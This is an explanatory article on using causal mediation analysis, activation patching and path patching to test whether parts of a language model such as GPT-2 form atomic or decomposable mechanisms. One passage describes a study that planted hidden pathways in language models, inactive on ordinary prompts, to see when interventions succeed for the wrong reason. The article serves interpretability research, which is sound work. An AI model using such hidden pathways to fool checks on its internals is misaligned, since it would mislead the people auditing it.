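# Causal mediation analysis for testing whether a neural mechanism is atomic or decomposable

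## What it means for part of a network to be atomic, decomposable or a cluster

Causal mediation analysis studies how a cause produces its effect by measuring how much of the effect passes through a chosen intermediate, called a mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) defined the measures. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied them to language models, where the cause is a change in the input text, the effect is a change in the model's prediction, and the mediator is some part of the network. The method has since become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It suits neural networks unusually well because an experimenter can stop the computation anywhere, overwrite a few numbers and let it continue.

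The method produces a list of parts with a number for each, but it doesn't determine whether those parts form one mechanism. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified eleven attention heads (units that move information between words) as actual or potential carriers of the name into the prediction. These heads might be one mechanism spread across eleven places, several mechanisms, or just a list. Eight of them were included because they had an effect above 2% and no other label, a choice that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) raises the opposite possibility, that the several name-copying heads are in effect a single head.

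### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Twelve layers work on it in turn, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

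$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention block has added its part. Follow the sum back to the start and the final stream equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything that any block ever wrote. This is why researchers can speak of one block's contribution at all. The contributions are not independent, though, since each block computes its output from what earlier blocks wrote.

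Each attention block in GPT-2 small contains twelve heads, for a total of 144 in the model. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer one, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and projects the result back. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons, although many researchers use "neuron" for a single entry of any activation vector. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit margin in the example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

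A direction is a fixed weighted combination of entries, and it can matter more than any single entry. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that you can apply a random invertible linear transformation to a space such as the residual stream, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. So there is no reason to think that the 402nd entry of the stream, for example, is meaningful by itself. The MLP's hidden layer is different because its non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which gives individual neurons a special status.

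Here, "component" means any part of a network that an experimenter can change on its own, such as a neuron, a head, a layer or a direction. Experimenters usually change a component by patching, which replaces its activation with its activation on another input, or by ablation, which removes its information by setting the activation to zero, an average or some other uninformative value.

### The running example: indirect-object identification

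Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and with the two names in either order. Over 100,000 such prompts GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object ("Mary") to the repeated subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit margin of 3.56. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) adopts it because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and reports 79.7% accuracy. (Wang and colleagues' higher figure only asks whether "Mary" outscores "John".)

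A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced roughly this procedure to 26 heads in seven classes. These heads form a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components, with their connections, proposed to explain one behaviour. Below, head 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role when the prompt repeats "John" |
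|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
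| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names like a name mover, but lower their scores |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until an experimenter ablates the name movers |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. Induction heads are named for predicting B after a pattern A B … A, but in this circuit their output acts as a pointer to the position of the first "John".

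Wang and colleagues expected the pointer to encode mainly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it instead encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of two attention layers with activations from prompts that kept the same order around "and" but had different names and extra text, both at the front and between the two occurrences. The model kept 93% of its logit margin, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When the substitute prompts changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. So researchers can label a head correctly while still mostly guessing at what information it sends.

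The task also depends on components outside the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLPs. Ablating most MLPs one at a time did little harm, but ablating all those after the first layer together destroyed the behaviour.

### Why one unit often does several jobs

Most neurons and attention heads seem to have more than one function. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the behaviour associated with both.

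The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (loosely, properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks, including one that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so one active feature looks like a faint presence of others, but rare features are seldom active together and the network can filter out much of the noise. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

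It is less certain whether superposition explains what happens inside large language models. Barez and colleagues still list it as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately, with a penalty for using many latents at once, in the hope that each latent will represent one recognisable thing.

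Kissane and colleagues used this tool to inspect all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, reading the ten latents most strongly tied to each. Only 14 heads appeared to have a single purpose, which suggests that about 90% do at least two things. That estimate depends on human judgement about which latents are related, so they checked one case without the autoencoder. They ablated each head of layer 10 on two unrelated tasks, copying a digit, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing a web address. Head 10.2, which is also one of the eight backup name movers in the table above, mattered most for both. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes another head with several roles. Depending on the text, it promotes the next item in a sequence, an acronym of earlier words, or a copy of an earlier token.

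One function can also be spread across several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention blocks with a larger number of learned units, and about 25% of those units correspond to more than one original head. If that reflects the original model, a head can be larger or smaller than the natural unit.

### What to intervene on

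*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate mediators. By its criteria, a good mediator uses little of the network, explains a wide range of inputs, affects the behaviour of interest and little else, and stays faithful to what the original model computes. No existing kind of mediator meets all four criteria.

Whole layers are the easiest to search because there are so few of them, but they are close to useless for telling functions apart. All the information in the model has to pass through each layer's output, so if an experimenter replaces that output with the one from another prompt, the model answers the other prompt, and every layer looks essential.

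Neurons and heads are finer units, and one can still test them individually. Both are parts of the trained network, so they can't be artifacts of the search method. Their weakness is polysemanticity, which means that intervening on one may disturb several functions. Heads have the advantages that they are few and track relations between tokens. But each head writes a whole vector, so it can have several roles, and other heads sometimes compensate when one changes.

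A set of neurons can capture a function that no single neuron carries, but $n$ neurons have $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. A single 768-entry vector has more than $10^{231}$, and even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $10^{43}$. These are too many to test, so researchers rank components individually and keep the top few, or add them greedily one at a time. Neither method is sure to find the best set, and both can miss components that matter only in combination. Testing a small set that someone has already proposed is much easier than finding one, since eleven particular heads have only 2,047 non-empty subsets.

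Directions, and subspaces that several directions span, are the most precise of the common options. A direction has the form

$$d = \alpha h_i + \beta h_j + \dots + b,$$

with the coefficients fixed across inputs. There are infinitely many, so researchers have to find good ones by optimisation, and that is the price. The coefficients were never part of the network, and a flexible enough search can learn a concept by itself instead of finding it in the model. Searching for a multidimensional subspace usually also requires a prior hypothesis and pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept at issue. Sparse autoencoders need no such hypothesis, but they reconstruct activations imperfectly.

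Some features are encoded non-linearly. Mueller and colleagues cite models that encode information in a vector's length, regardless of its direction. Few established methods exist for finding such mediators.

The choice of unit matters because an experiment can only find divisions that its interventions can make. For example, a researcher who ablates nothing smaller than an attention head cannot distinguish two functions within the same head.

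### Three senses of "atomic"

"Atomic" has at least three meanings here, and a component can be atomic in one sense but not another. The 2024 preprint of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* calls neurons and attention heads "atomic units of the computation graph", meaning the basic pieces of the architecture's computation. A neuron fits this description well, but a head in GPT-2 small fits it less well because its output has 64 numbers before the final projection.

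In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) instead call a feature atomic if it does not consist of smaller features. A latent for Einstein is not atomic in this sense, because it breaks down into latents for things like "scientist" and "Germany".

In the remaining, experimental sense, a component or set is atomic if no tested intervention splits it into parts with separately controllable effects, and decomposable if some intervention does. Both words have this meaning from here on. Even a small component can be decomposable. Wang and colleagues' path patching changes what one downstream component receives from a head without changing what the others receive, and in principle the same method can separate the effects of a single neuron.

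Atomicity in this sense is always relative to what the experimenter tried, as the S-inhibition heads show. Wang and colleagues patched all four at once with activations from altered prompts. When the alteration reversed both the position of the repeated name and its identity, the logit margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so that the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Had they stopped there, the four heads would have looked like a single switch. But reversing the position alone gave −0.99, and reversing the identity alone gave 1.77. The formula

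$$\text{margin} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

fits all six combinations that they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the original margin. $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $T$ works the same way for identity, with 0 for an unrelated name. The set is decomposable, and the division that this experiment found is between two signals. It does not show which head carries which.

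What a test reveals about a component also depends on the inputs. Testing head 10.2 only on sentences about Mary and John would not show that it also completes web addresses. The difference between induction heads 5.1 and 5.5 is subtler. Both attend to the expected next token when a long stretch of text repeats. When Kissane and colleagues altered such examples so that only one preceding token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected next token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. A dataset of only long repeats would make the two heads look interchangeable.

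The choice of outcome can also hide a division. A component that raised the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally would not change the logit margin between them, even if it made both names much more likely than any other word.

One convincing split is enough to show that a component is decomposable. "Atomic" is a weaker conclusion, because it may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right intervention. This need not be a defect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. One neuroscientist can treat a nerve cell's firing as a simple event while another explains it by ion channels, and neither level is the real one. That seems right. The researcher's purpose may determine the level, but it does not change whether a given intervention on given inputs splits a given component.

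### When a set of components is a mechanism

A set such as the eleven heads can be decomposable and still be one mechanism, just as an engine is one machine with many parts. Showing that it is one mechanism means showing that the parts work together, and what this requires depends on how "mechanism" is defined.

Mueller and colleagues report that the causality literature defines a mechanism as a causal chain from an input to an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), where they try to define what makes interpretability research "mechanistic". They require, among other things, that an explanation refer to real entities inside the model and be falsifiable. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the causal requirement as a continuous chain of steps from cause to phenomenon,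 which rules out mere correlations.

Philosophers of science often define a mechanism somewhat more broadly, as entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. Williams and colleagues adopt this definition, and Barez and colleagues use a similar one. In practice, the standard is often looser still. Mueller and colleagues count any study of a model's internal components as mechanistic interpretability, and they note that some studies identify only an unordered set of relevant components.

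If a mechanism in the strict sense is the whole chain from the sentence to the answer, the eleven heads are at most its last part, because they all act at the final token, in layers 9 to 11. The 26-head circuit is the better candidate. The eleven heads have a better claim to being a mechanism in the sense of a group of organised parts, because the S-inhibition heads steer the three main name movers together, and Wang and colleagues report that the later heads in these classes depend on the earlier ones. Under the loosest usage, any eleven heads with measurable effects would qualify, which makes the word too broad to be useful.

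A grouping is a set of components listed together for convenience, without evidence that they cooperate. A cluster is a set that someone has proposed as one mechanism but not yet tested. The backup name movers began as a grouping, because researchers selected them with a threshold and gave them a shared label. They become a cluster once someone claims that they do one job together.

Mueller and colleagues suggest looking for clusters by grouping components that behave similarly over a dataset and then intervening on all of them at once, an approach they say few researchers have pursued. Even a large effect from such an intervention would not show that the components form a cluster, because eleven unrelated heads that each made "Mary" a slightly more likely output could together have a large effect too.

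## How mediation analysis measures the role of a component

Researchers borrowed their measures of effect from medicine, where the goal was to find how much of a treatment's benefit comes through something else the treatment changes.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect on recovery therefore combines a direct effect with an indirect effect that passes through aspirin, the mediator.

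A doctor could remove aspirin's part by fixing every patient's intake at the same level and comparing treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls the difference a controlled direct effect. This method can't measure an indirect effect, because there is no variable to hold constant that would block the direct path. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. Any resulting change in recovery must come through the aspirin, and this change is the natural indirect effect. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery when patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have without it.

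Write $Y(x, m)$ for the outcome when the input is $x$ and the mediator has the value $m$, and $M(x)$ for the value that the mediator takes by itself under $x$. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)),\\
\text{direct} &= Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x)),\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)).
\end{aligned}$$

The term $Y(x, M(x'))$ is a nested counterfactual: the outcome for a patient who has not had the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have if treated. Such patients don't normally exist. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. A trial randomises the drug, but patients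 still choose how much aspirin to take. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, set out the assumptions researchers need, including that they have measured the common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Researchers can't confirm some of these assumptions from the data.

### From patients to prompts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, replace the patient with a language model and the aspirin with a neuron or attention head. This removes most of the statistical difficulty. A patient can't be observed both with and without the drug, but an experimenter can rerun the same sentence through a trained model under any intervention and compute the nested counterfactual directly.

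Their main example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. Vig and colleagues express every effect relative to the starting ratio, so the total effect is

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

The average total effect in GPT-2 small was about 112 over a dataset built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. It was 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training rather than the architecture.

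To find the indirect effect through one neuron, an experimenter needs three forward runs:

1. Run "The man said that" and save the neuron's activation at the word "man".
2. Run "The nurse said that" without interference and record the ratio, 0.14.
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but overwrite the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the saved one. Let the later layers compute from there, and record the new ratio.

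If the ratio in the last run were 0.21, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. Measuring the direct effect takes one more run, with "man" in the text and the neuron held at its "nurse" value. The two unpatched runs are the same for every component, so measuring the indirect effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per pair of sentences.

### When direct and indirect effects add up to the total

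It would be convenient if the direct and indirect effects always summed to the total, since one could then say that a head carries, for example, 30% of an effect and the rest of the network 70%. Subtracting both from the total leaves

$$I = Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x, M(x)).$$

The first two terms give the mediator's effect when the input is $x'$. The last two, with their signs reversed, give its effect when the input is $x$. So $I$ is zero exactly when the mediator makes the same difference under both inputs, as it does in any linear system. $I$ measures the interaction between the input change and the mediator, which is the effect of changing both minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

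Pearl gives an example in which a drug's effect comes entirely from its interaction with aspirin. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treated patient recovers.

The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect if they are measured from different starting points. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020) invent a student whose college readiness is 4 without a preparation course and 9 with it, and would be 7 if the course left the student's self-awareness unchanged. The direct effect is 3 (from 4 to 7) and the indirect effect is 2 (from 7 to 9). But the split might be different if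 self-awareness were changed first and the course added afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues think this reveals what they call an arbitrary assumption in the original question, that the two effects are separate and don't interact, rather than a weakness in the definitions.

Neural networks are far from linear, so Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the sum nearly held for attention heads. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The mediator was a head's attention weights from the pronoun. For every head and sentence they compared its effect under the original pronoun with its effect under the changed one, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, with an R² of 0.78. The two effects therefore agree on average,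 although with a fair amount of scatter in individual cases. (Whether the effects of several heads add up to their joint effect is a separate matter.)

This result is probably due partly to the small size of the effects. The average total effect on these sentences in GPT-2 small was only 0.25, compared with about 112 for the professions. A ratio of probabilities is the exponential of a difference in log-probabilities, and an exponential is close to a straight line only over a short range. Whether two influences interact therefore depends partly on how the experimenter measures the outcome. If two changes each double the ratio and add exactly on the logarithmic scale, each has an effect of 1 on its own, but together they have an effect of 3.

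*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the near-equality. It proves that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the input change moves the mediator, how far it moves everything that bypasses the mediator, and how sharply the later computation curves. Changing a single pronoun moves the mediator and everything that bypasses it only slightly. But the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee a small interaction, because the residual stream carries information around every component.

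### Is the component needed, or is it enough?

Most experimenters start from a clean prompt on which the model succeeds and a corrupted one on which it fails. Patching a component's corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, shows whether the component is needed for the behaviour. Patching its clean activation into the corrupted run, called denoising, shows whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

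Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric. They imagine a component C that depends on A and B, needing either both or only one. Suppose the output is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent, and that A and B are both active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one.

| How C depends on A and B | Gain from restoring A in the corrupted run | Loss from corrupting A in the clean run | Interaction |
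|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs either one | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An experimenter will miss A by only restoring components when C needs both, or by only corrupting them when either is enough. The last column, the loss minus the gain, equals the $I$ defined above. So $I$ measures both how far the direct and indirect effects are from summing to the total effect and how much a component's necessity differs from its sufficiency.

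The disagreement can be large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each method and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between them was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. On indirect-object identification (the Mary and John task), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt differed more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation in this last case was only 0.15. So a list of "important heads" for indirect-object identification may depend more on the direction of patching and the choice of corrupted prompt than on the model.

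The sign of the interaction also varies between heads. It is negative for name-mover head 9.9, so removing the head from a clean run hurts performance less than restoring it to a corrupted run helps. It is positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest treating the interaction as information about how a component works with others, which seems more useful than trying to eliminate it.

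Some researchers benchmark their methods on small transformers compiled from a known program instead of trained on data. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any mediator in 99 of 129 such models, so a method could do well on them and still rank heads badly in GPT-2.

Restoring a single component can also bring back a behaviour even if that component performs only a small part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which recognises the pair. If an experimenter corrupts both words and restores only the neuron's activation, the behaviour comes back, because that activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head does not bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. In general, restoring a later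 component can bring in the results of more of the computation from the clean run.

### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation replaces a component's activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it is arbitrary, and later components may never have received it. The average over a dataset is slightly better because it keeps what the inputs have in common. Neither value normally comes from a particular changed input, so strictly speaking the result is not an indirect effect in Pearl's sense.

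Replacing a component's activation with its value on another input lets the experimenter choose what to change. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and type of question the same. This method can't detect components that respond identically to both prompts. For example, patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not ones that only represent that the answer should be a country.

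In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) show that the same attention heads can look relevant or irrelevant depending on the replacement activation. They used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with different numbers, which GPT-2 small continues with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the prompt's encoding and passed the result only through head 5.6, the figure dropped to 82.5%, and for head 6.1 it dropped to 83.9%. When they instead gave either head its activation from a prompt with a different number, the figure hardly changed (88.0% and 88.3%). They speculate that these heads help the model recognise that there is a number before the hyphen, mostly regardless of which number it is. That would explain the results, because noise destroys this information while a different number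 preserves it.

### Activations that the network never produces

Every replacement risks putting the network in a state that no real input would cause. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), this is the usual argument against using zeros or averages as replacement values. Using values from real inputs reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a patched run still combines parts of two runs.

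Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that combining coordinates from two activations can produce a point outside the region the activations came from. For example, if a network's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same thing eventually happens with nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

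Patching a component into a state outside its natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But if the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, the patch may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways to see which successful interventions had relied on them.

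Checking how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not work as a safeguard against false successes. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying them. A better test confined each later neuron to the range it shows on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the result remained. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but poorly in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

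How often this happens without planted pathways is less clear. In unmodified GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on one task did. That happened only after an optimiser had searched for an effective direction at the final token, with the genuine directions excluded. Patching whole heads in GPT-2 is therefore probably less risky than patching a direction found by an optimiser, although Liu and Chen's test can miss the subtler kind of pathway.

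### Effects along a single path

Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream that reads from it. If head A influences the output, a later head B may be passing on A's signal, or A may act on the output directly while B amplifies or dampens A's signal. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases.

Pearl also defined a finer measure, the path-specific effect, which is the effect that travels along chosen routes only. He defines it by giving each variable its own version of its inputs. An input takes its changed value if its connection to that variable is on a chosen route, and its original value if not. Such effects are often impossible to estimate from data about people, even under strong assumptions, but an experimenter can compute them in a neural network.

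The tool for this is Wang and colleagues' path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total. Written out in full, with a separate label for each appearance of the input, the output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Normally all four labels stand for the same input, and each one marks the start of a different path. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ changes $x_1$ and $x_3$ together. Path patching can change $x_3$ alone, which alters what $f_1$ receives from $f_0$ but leaves $f_0$'s direct contribution to the output intact. If the output stays the same, the path from $f_0$ to $f_1$ doesn't matter for this pair of inputs.

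Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the technique to test the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer attention-only model. In that account, an induction head finds its match using only information from a previous-token head. The paths in this account explained just 28.2% of the two induction heads' contribution to the model's predictions, where 0% is no better than treating the heads as irrelevant. Adding paths through other first-layer heads and allowing for matches longer than one token raised the figure to 55.2%.

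They then looked at the words on which the account still failed, and many had appeared earlier in the text. One of the heads, 1.5, also seemed to copy words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. When the researchers included the paths for this behavior, the account explained 73.5%. They found this apparent second role only by examining individual errors, because averaging over all text had hidden it.

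Path patching, like other tests of whether a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour, can miss redundant components. If several identical components determine an answer by majority vote, any set containing a majority of them explains the behaviour perfectly, so a researcher could stop there and never find the rest.

### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things look causally connected when they aren't. An experimenter sets a network's activations directly, so no hidden cause can produce both the patch and the outcome. But the choice of inputs can still introduce confounding. For example, replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender but also removes a profession from the sentence. A component that responds only to professions could then show an indirect effect, and a reader could mistake it for a gender neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a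 text on the theory of deep learning, lists patching correlated variables together as one of the method's main risks.

Researchers are more likely to mistake a correlation for a component's effect when they use whatever prompts they have instead of constructing matched pairs. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) looked for the MLP blocks responsible for toxic language in Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. Some topics attract both certain kinds of question and more toxic answers, so a block that only responds to the topic can appear to cause toxicity. They sorted the prompts into three topics and reweighted the data to balance them. After this adjustment, the estimated responsibility was spread more evenly across the blocks, especially in Bloomz.

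The experiments are preliminary. Three clusters represent topic only coarsely, and Fotouhi and colleagues had not yet disabled the blocks they identified to see whether toxicity fell. Still, failing to control for topic could produce what looks like a compact "toxicity module", and anyone proposing a cluster from similar measurements should rule that out first.

### What a whole layer shows

Suppose that an experimenter avoids all these problems and finds a component with a very large indirect effect. An extreme case shows how little this reveals about the component's internal structure. Let the mediator be the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position. Since everything has to pass through it,

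$$Y(x, M(x')) = Y(x', M(x')) \quad\text{and}\quad Y(x', M(x)) = Y(x, M(x)).$$

The indirect effect then equals the total effect, and the direct effect and the interaction are both zero. The layer is both necessary and sufficient. Vig and colleagues note that patching all of a model's neurons at once has the same result. By every measure described so far, any whole layer is a perfect mediator for any task and any pair of inputs of the same length, even in an untrained network.

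The residual stream after a layer carries the full effect of any change to the prompt, but it is decomposable because it holds many separate variables. In GPT-2 small, the stream after layer 8 contains both the position signal and the identity signal from the S-inhibition heads, and Wang and colleagues reversed the two signals separately.

The same reasoning applies to a single head or neuron, though less obviously. A large indirect effect shows that the mediator influences the output, but not that the mediator is atomic. No calculation from the four outcomes $Y(x, M(x))$, $Y(x', M(x'))$, $Y(x', M(x))$ and $Y(x, M(x'))$ could show that, because the mediator always changes as a whole or not at all.

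## Comparing a joint effect with the sum of separate effects

An experimenter can change each of several components alone and then all of them at once. Comparing the results shows whether the effect of one component depends on the state of the others, which no measurement of a single component can show.

### Interaction in pairs and larger sets

Let $E(A)$ be the effect of intervening on component A alone, and $E(A,B)$ the joint effect of intervening on A and B together. Their interaction has the same form as the one between an input change and a mediator:

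$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

Three components can also have an interaction that doesn't appear in any pair. The Möbius formula gives the general definition for a set $T$:

$$I(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, E(S).$$

Here $S$ runs over the subsets of $T$, $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$, and changing nothing has an effect of zero. For three components the formula becomes

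$$I(A,B,C) = E(A,B,C) - E(A,B) - E(A,C) - E(B,C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C).$$

The term for $T$ is the joint effect of $T$ minus the sum of the terms for its smaller subsets. For a single component, it equals the separate effect. The terms for all subsets of $T$ add up to the joint effect.

The eleven name-mover and backup heads of GPT-2 small have 2,047 such terms: 11 separate effects, 55 pair interactions, 165 triple interactions and 1,816 larger ones. The gap between the heads' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects is the total of the 2,036 interactions. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a gap near zero doesn't show that the heads act independently.

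### A toy case with two components

Suppose that a model's logit margin is 4, and that an experimenter ablates component A, component B or both. Consider three arrangements:

- **Independent contributors.** A adds 1 to the margin, B adds 2, and the rest of the network adds 1.
- **Interchangeable copies.** Either component can supply the whole margin without the other.
- **A chain or joint requirement.** The margin is 0 unless both components work.

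The experimenter could also start with both components ablated and then restore one or both, letting each restored component compute normally from whatever input reaches it. The table gives the effects of changing A alone, B alone, and both together, in that order.

| Arrangement | Loss from ablation | Interaction | Gain from restoration | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributors | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
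| Interchangeable copies | 0, 0, 4 | +4 | 4, 4, 4 | −4 |
| Chain or joint requirement | 4, 4, 4 | −4 | 0, 0, 4 | +4 |

The signs reverse because both calculations use the same four margins. The interaction under ablation is $v(A) + v(B) - v(A,B) - v(\varnothing)$, where $v$ is the margin when only the listed components are working. The interaction under restoration is the negative of this expression.

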